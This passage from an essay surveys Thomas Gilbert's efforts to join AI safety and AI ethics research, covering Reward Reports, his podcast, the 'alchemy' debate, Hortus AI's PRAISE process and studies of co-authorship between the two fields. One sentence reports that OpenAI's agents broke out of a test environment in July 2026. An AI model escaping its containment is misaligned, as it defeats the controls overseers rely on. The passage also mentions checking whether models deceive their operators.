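In this exercise, Gilbert and colleagues found no single contact for feedback and no timetable for retraining the model, and they left the field on measurement blank. They identified several possible goals for the learning process: keeping up a conversation, improving with users' feedback, or some sustainable mix of the two within safety limits. As of September 2022, Meta could still reorder or reinterpret those goals after release. Users could vote a message up or down and choose a complaint from a list, or raise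 a matter on the project's GitHub page, where response times varied widely, but they could not directly contest anything larger than a message.

The evaluation results also depended on who did the judging. Paid crowdworkers reviewed a sample of users' conversations and agreed with 70 percent of the users' likes and 79 percent of their dislikes. They disagreed more about the reasons. With a smaller version of the chatbot, crowdworkers were far more likely to say an answer was off topic, while users were more likely to call it rude or inappropriate. If Meta had relied on the crowdworkers' reasons alone, it might have worked on relevance when its users were complaining about rude or inappropriate answers.

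So the form can expose unanswered questions, even to people outside the company. The example is much weaker evidence that developers will adopt the form. Outside researchers can ask who has a veto over the chatbot, but they can't give anyone a veto or commit Meta to a retraining date. The other examples, which cover a game-playing system from DeepMind, film recommendations and traffic control, are also there to illustrate the format.

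### Irreversible harm and ignored complaints

A changelog is useful only if people can still make the next change. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and caused a trillion-dollar loss on the stock market. Gilbert and colleagues treat it as a warning of what could happen when many learning systems adapt to each other before regulators can intervene. The market's loss was brief, but a pedestrian's death is permanent, as is the kind of catastrophe that AI safety researchers fear most.

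Dobbe and colleagues' rule that developers must settle fatal problems in advance is a partial answer. The white paper contains more specific precautions for systems with many learning agents. Designers would have to show that losses cannot spread beyond a set limit, and describe their simulations in enough detail for regulators to check the agents' learned behaviour.

These precautions work only if people can recognize a fatal problem beforehand, and another example in the white paper suggests that this is difficult. In 2016, extreme weather and low output from wind farms left South Australia short of electricity. The grid automatically drew more from neighbouring Victoria, which overloaded the connection between the two states. South Australia was cut off, and its grid failed completely. The electricity rules were ambiguous about what companies had to do in abnormal conditions, and market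 operators and generators failed to communicate. Before the storm, someone deciding which problems were fatal and which could wait might easily have put off fixing the ambiguous rules.

Gilbert and colleagues conceded in 2022 that existing theory was not enough to document in advance how learning agents will adapt to one another. Deliberation can't fill that gap. People can agree never to deploy a system whose worst failure they cannot limit, and safety researchers would probably welcome such an agreement, but finding that limit still takes technical work.

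Developers may also listen to dissent and change nothing. Dobbe and colleagues recognize that a few technology companies control much of AI development, and they call for democratic oversight with "teeth". Gilbert and colleagues look to the law to provide it. To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that the designers could have foreseen and prevented the harm. A Reward Report that listed the danger as a known failure mode would be useful evidence, and Gilbert and colleagues call the reports "design receipts". They also suggest that regulators could treat a large fleet as a common carrier, a business with a duty to give everyone fair access, and let an outside body set or oversee its performance.

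A company that expects people to use its report in legal claims against it has a reason to list few known failures. Voluntary reports would therefore be least informative where people most need them. This strengthens the white paper's case for making the reports part of external oversight in safety-critical areas. Gilbert thinks self-driving fleets will probably have to become public utilities or answer to public officials, but says it is unclear how companies and governments should coordinate their commitments. Until they work that out, the petition about the school street will depend on whether the city is willing to use its existing powers over its roads.

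## Gilbert's public criticism of both camps, and other attempts to join them

Since 2023 Gilbert has spoken to a wider audience, on a podcast, in the press and before city officials. He has discussed the two research communities, but he has said more about the companies that build AI.

### The Retort

In the autumn of 2023 Gilbert started a podcast, The Retort, with Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who had worked on Reward Reports. *Announcing The Retort podcast* promised that listeners would not have to be "just on the side of safety or ethics". The planned topics included where researchers in the two communities were leading people astray and where they should work together. The announcement appeared in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, so it is better evidence of what the hosts planned to discuss than of what Gilbert thinks.

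The episode descriptions are limited in the same way. In *As Above, So Below*, Lambert and Gilbert discussed AI safety as a field, alchemy, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a language model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. In *Techno-optimism*, from October 2023, they discussed a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. The description presents the manifesto as part of a "third wave" that opposes both communities, which sounds like the accelerationists Häggström wanted the two to unite against. The episode's full title ends with the question "Safety, Ethics, or Fascism?", but the description doesn't give Gilbert's answer.

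*Avoiding the AI burnout* (2024), an episode of The Retort, included an update on AI ethics versus AI safety, along with discussion of the hosts' summer travels and a book about anxious teenagers. Lambert and Gilbert's *The Retort AI Podcast* lists 30 episodes from November 2023 to February 2025, and this is the only one whose summary names both communities. Most of the others deal with new models, regulation and the AI companies.

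### AI as alchemy

Gilbert's own views are clearer in an interview he gave VentureBeat soon after the podcast began. He called much of today's AI research a form of alchemy. Critics of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had already used the word to mean that the field lacked rigour, but Gilbert meant it more literally. He said the people building AI "actually think that what they're doing is magical", treat intelligence as a single quantity that grows with data and computing power, and work in secret, as alchemists did. He added that users' sense of magic comes from the chat interface, not from the model behind it.

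Gilbert said that many claims about existential risk lack rigorous evidence but are "highly worthy of investigation scientifically". He objected to making them a political priority. Legislators were hearing from a small circle of engineers about systems whose mechanisms nobody understood well, and had no way to check what they heard. He said that without accountability, neither the politics nor the science would be good.

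The science and the politics are hard to keep as far apart as Gilbert would like. A government may have to decide how to prepare for a catastrophe while researchers are still arguing about whether it could happen. Researchers also have more to investigate than they did in 2023, including an actual loss of control in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment.

In the interview, Gilbert criticizes AI companies and the vocabulary they share with AI safety, such as "superintelligence". He says little that an ethics researcher would object to. His criticism of AI ethics is in the joint papers, where Dobbe and colleagues argue that tools for measuring fairness postpone the question of what a system is for.

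That same week, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the charge of alchemy. It was unclear whether he was answering Gilbert, according to VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*. LeCun found it funny that people who credit theory with "magical properties" dismiss sound engineering and empirical science as alchemy. He linked to a talk comparing deep learning to the telescope, the steam engine and the airplane.

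Gilbert replied that engineers built such things on natural science. He said they can dam a stream or a river because the same theory covers both, whereas large language models are "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate". The steam engine is a counterexample to his argument and supports LeCun's point that people have often built useful machines first and understood them later. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines.

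Gilbert also said that LeCun's generation had fought to have its methods accepted as science, while many younger researchers at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic no longer cared about that. He had some support from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, who had compared training a neural network to alchemy in May 2023, but one executive's metaphor doesn't establish what a generation believes. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because it would hold even if LeCun were right about the engineering, since well-built systems still need inspection.

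### Hortus AI

Gilbert publicly launched a company, Hortus AI, on February 18, 2025. Its mission, according to New America, is to empower local communities to integrate AI "on their own terms". In a white paper released the same day, *A Sustainable Path for AI Development to Empower Communities*, Gilbert (2025) argues that RLHF treats the public as a passive source of data, because companies collect people's preferences to improve products whose purpose the public had no part in choosing.

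*AI of, by, and for the People*, by Gilbert and Jiri Rutner, who works for the city manager of San José, develops the complaint for local governments. They argue that companies adjust their models by adding up the preferences of individual customers, but that privacy, autonomy and equity matter to people as citizens. Software can also affect a whole population, not only its users. Their example is Cruise, a self-driving car company that lost the trust of residents in Austin and San Francisco.

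Their alternative is called PRAISE, for Public and Responsible AI through Societal Empowerment. The public decides how a system should work, and the company answers for making it work that way. The process has four steps, which a city buying a chatbot for small businesses might follow like this:

| Step | What it requires | A city's business chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Distill | A public body specifies the system's purpose | Answer questions about permits, and pass legal disputes to a person |
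| Disclose | The public side decides what the vendor must reveal, and the vendor reveals it | How often does the chatbot misstate the rules? |
| Deliberate | The public decides how to proceed | Launch it for permits only, or not at all |
| Deploy | The vendor carries out the decision | Run the chatbot within those limits |

New York already has such a chatbot, MyCity. According to InnovateUS's *Ensuring Successful AI Adoption*, Gilbert told a workshop for public servants that MyCity had suggested business owners commit arson for the insurance money. He also mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that promised refunds the airline never meant to pay. Both failures are good reasons to make vendors disclose their test results. But they are plain malfunctions, and nobody needs to consult the public to recognize them.

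PRAISE works less well when the public body is the cause of the complaint. In the Rekognition case, the public client was a sheriff's office. If the sheriff had written the specification and Amazon had met it, the people whose photos the office searched would have been no better off. Gilbert and Rutner recognize that police, health services and courts often answer to different levels of government, and encourage these bodies to coordinate. They don't say who should prevail when the police want a system and the residents don't.

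Gilbert came closer to an answer the day after the launch, in testimony to the New York City Council. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Thomas Gilbert, Founder and CEO of Hortus AI* (2025), he supported three bills on police surveillance. One would make the police evaluate and report on the private surveillance technologies they use, another would require regular audits of their facial recognition, and the third would keep their policies on impact and use public. Here an elected council, rather than the police themselves, oversees how the police use the technology.

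The testimony also contains Gilbert's clearest recent statement about safety. He contrasted Robert Moses, who rebuilt much of New York in the name of public safety, with the writer Jane Jacobs. For Jacobs, a street was safe if it separated public from private space, had shopkeepers and residents watching over it, and was used regularly. Gilbert concluded that technology does not make a street safe, and that AI systems are safe "because of their commitments to and from public interests".

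Under this definition, as in the joint papers, "safety" includes harms that AI ethics researchers study. The definition fits catastrophic risk less well. Neighbours can watch a street, and a city can turn down a chatbot, but neither can decide whether a company trains a more dangerous model in another state. Refusing that model would not protect a community from it either.

The white paper and the article with Rutner do not discuss the split between AI safety and AI ethics. Gilbert's latest dated statements on these subjects appear to be from February 2025, and by then he was addressing cities and vendors. The earlier argument is still recognizable in PRAISE, where the question of what a system is for comes before the question of how well it works. But AI ethics researchers already study most of the harms PRAISE could prevent.

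### How separate are the two communities?

Bristow and colleagues would say that Gilbert has lost little by leaving the two camps, because they consider the division a false binary. Both sides want regulation, distrust technology companies' assurances and worry that design flaws will become harder to reverse. Opinions also vary on many other questions, such as whether to release powerful models openly. Bristow and colleagues worry that people will start to take all their opinions from one camp, which political scientists call ideological sorting. This leaves fewer people whom both sides trust. The distrust is already bad enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some references and thanked their reviewers without naming them.

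If the camps are a caricature, researchers from the two fields should often write papers together. Roytburg and Miller looked for such collaborations in 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant matches. Based on which keywords appeared, they classed the remaining 6,442 papers as pure safety (2,874), pure ethics (2,959) or mixed (609). They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

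Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay inside one community. If people chose co-authors regardless of field, the figure would be about half, so the separation is real. But their description of these collaborators as working exclusively on safety or ethics can't be right, because 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in the network are mixed. A pure safety author also could never have a pure ethics co-author, because their joint paper would have to belong to both categories.

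The other percentages in the study suggest that the calculation assigned mixed authors to whichever side they were nearer. Among safety researchers, 73.5 percent of links stay inside the field, and among ethics researchers 68.2 percent do. For every 100 links between two safety researchers, that implies about 36 links between the fields and 77 between two ethics researchers. Of those 213 links, 177 stay inside a field, which is 83.1 percent, and none are left over for a mixed group.

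The labels are also somewhat circular. Writing a safety paper together makes two people both look more like safety researchers, so co-authors will tend to have matching labels. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling doesn't remove this effect.

Their other well-known figure needs more correction. The abstract attributes over 85 percent of the connections between the communities to 5 percent of papers, but the results section reports on authors instead. It finds that the 5 percent of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of collaboration between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure is still 86.4 percent. Well-connected people apparently hold the whole network together, so their importance is weak evidence about this particular divide.

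A better measure is how easily researchers can reach each other through co-authors. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are random. The gap is noticeable but far from complete separation. The study also omits safety researchers' preprints and blogs, and it can't detect people who read each other without collaborating. On the whole, it supports Bristow and colleagues more than its headline suggests. The two communities do keep to themselves, but about half of the authors who publish repeatedly have used the language of both.

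### Communities, worldviews or problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish three things that people might try to bridge: the two communities, by connecting their members and institutions; their worldviews, meaning the moral and political values behind their priorities; and their problems, by finding questions that both have reason to work on.

Roytburg and Miller mostly want to bridge communities. They believe the obstacles are more social than intellectual, and recommend joint conference tracks with mixed review panels, which would require technical and social scientists to write together. They also suggest shared tests, such as one that requires a model to resist attempts to break its safeguards while treating different groups fairly. Bristow and colleagues focus more on individuals, and ask people to say publicly when the other side is right.

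Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh start with the problems the two fields share, rather than with their communities or worldviews. They compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, using software to group the topics and then classifying risks and remedies by hand. Ethics researchers had concentrated on injustice and tangible harms, and safety researchers on anticipating the risks of new capabilities, but both wrote about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect that working on such problems will eventually bring the communities together too. They chose this approach partly for a practical reason, because studying the communities or their worldviews would have required anthropological or sociological research. So they argue for starting with problems but don't show that the other approaches would fail.

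Researchers in the two camps can also work on the same topic but try to solve different problems. An ethics researcher who asks for transparency usually wants the people affected by a decision to understand it. A safety researcher may want to examine a model's internals to see whether it is deceiving its operators. The same technique could help with both, but a clear explanation of why a loan applicant was rejected would not show whether a model is deceptive.

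Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend "critical bridging", in which researchers map the points on which they cannot agree and work together where they can, through debates, joint attempts to break a system or jointly designed evaluations. They contrast this with open hostility, refusal to engage, and "compartmentalized coexistence", in which the two groups attend the same conference but stay in separate rooms, one working on fairness and the other on alignment, and no one examines how the two interact.

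Gilbert does not seem to have used these categories, but his proposal fits best under bridging problems. He asks both communities to work on what a system is for and who gets to decide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found overlap by looking for problems that both literatures already discuss, while Gilbert's joint papers describe one that both tend to skip. His case is harder to make because researchers first have to accept that they have missed something.

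The theory behind it also requires the two camps to bring their worldviews somewhat closer together. Dobbe and colleagues want safety researchers to give up the idea of one correct ranking of human values, and want critics of AI to accept that values can be on a par. Few people change their philosophy to collaborate. A Reward Report requires much less, but the two camps could easily end up working on it separately. A safety researcher could fill in the known failure modes and an ethicist the differences between demographic groups, and they might never discuss whether fixing one makes the other worse.

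### Reasons to stay apart

Some ethics researchers deny that the two camps were ever united. In a 2023 essay reposted by OODA Loop, the linguist Emily Bender called the talk of a "schism" between them ahistorical, since the word implies that they were once one group. She contrasted people who study actual harms with people whose fears come from "fantasies" of all-powerful machines. Anyone who shares that view would lose credibility in a merger and gain nothing.

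Others object to AI safety's origins. Bristow and colleagues report that critics trace its ideas to futurist movements and, in some cases, to eugenics. Critics also accuse its advocates of conflicts of interest in Washington, where some have advised on policy. A merger could lend these advocates the moral standing of researchers who work with marginalized groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see a related danger in superficial cooperation, which lets one side use the other's concerns as cover without changing what it does.

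Safety researchers have their own reasons to resist a joint agenda. If AI might soon escape human control, and nobody can reliably give it acceptable goals, a joint agenda could use up time that they think the world does not have. According to Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers also resent having their ideas dismissed because of other beliefs held by the people who first proposed them, and some feel that colleagues have punished them for raising the danger in good faith.

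Bristow and colleagues try to separate the objections using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception. A concept, such as justice, is an abstract idea that most people accept, and a conception is a particular account of what that idea requires. An ethics researcher could accept the concept of AI safety and reject the futurists' conception of it. Some ethics researchers would also first want a concession that talk of extinction benefits technology companies whether or not the danger is real.

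That might settle the quarrel over ideology, but it would not change anyone's estimate of the danger. For disagreements about the danger, Bristow and colleagues suggest adversarial collaborations, in which opponents work together to identify the testable assumptions they disagree on. The opponents could still disagree about what AI is for, as long as they agreed on what they would expect to see if either side were right.
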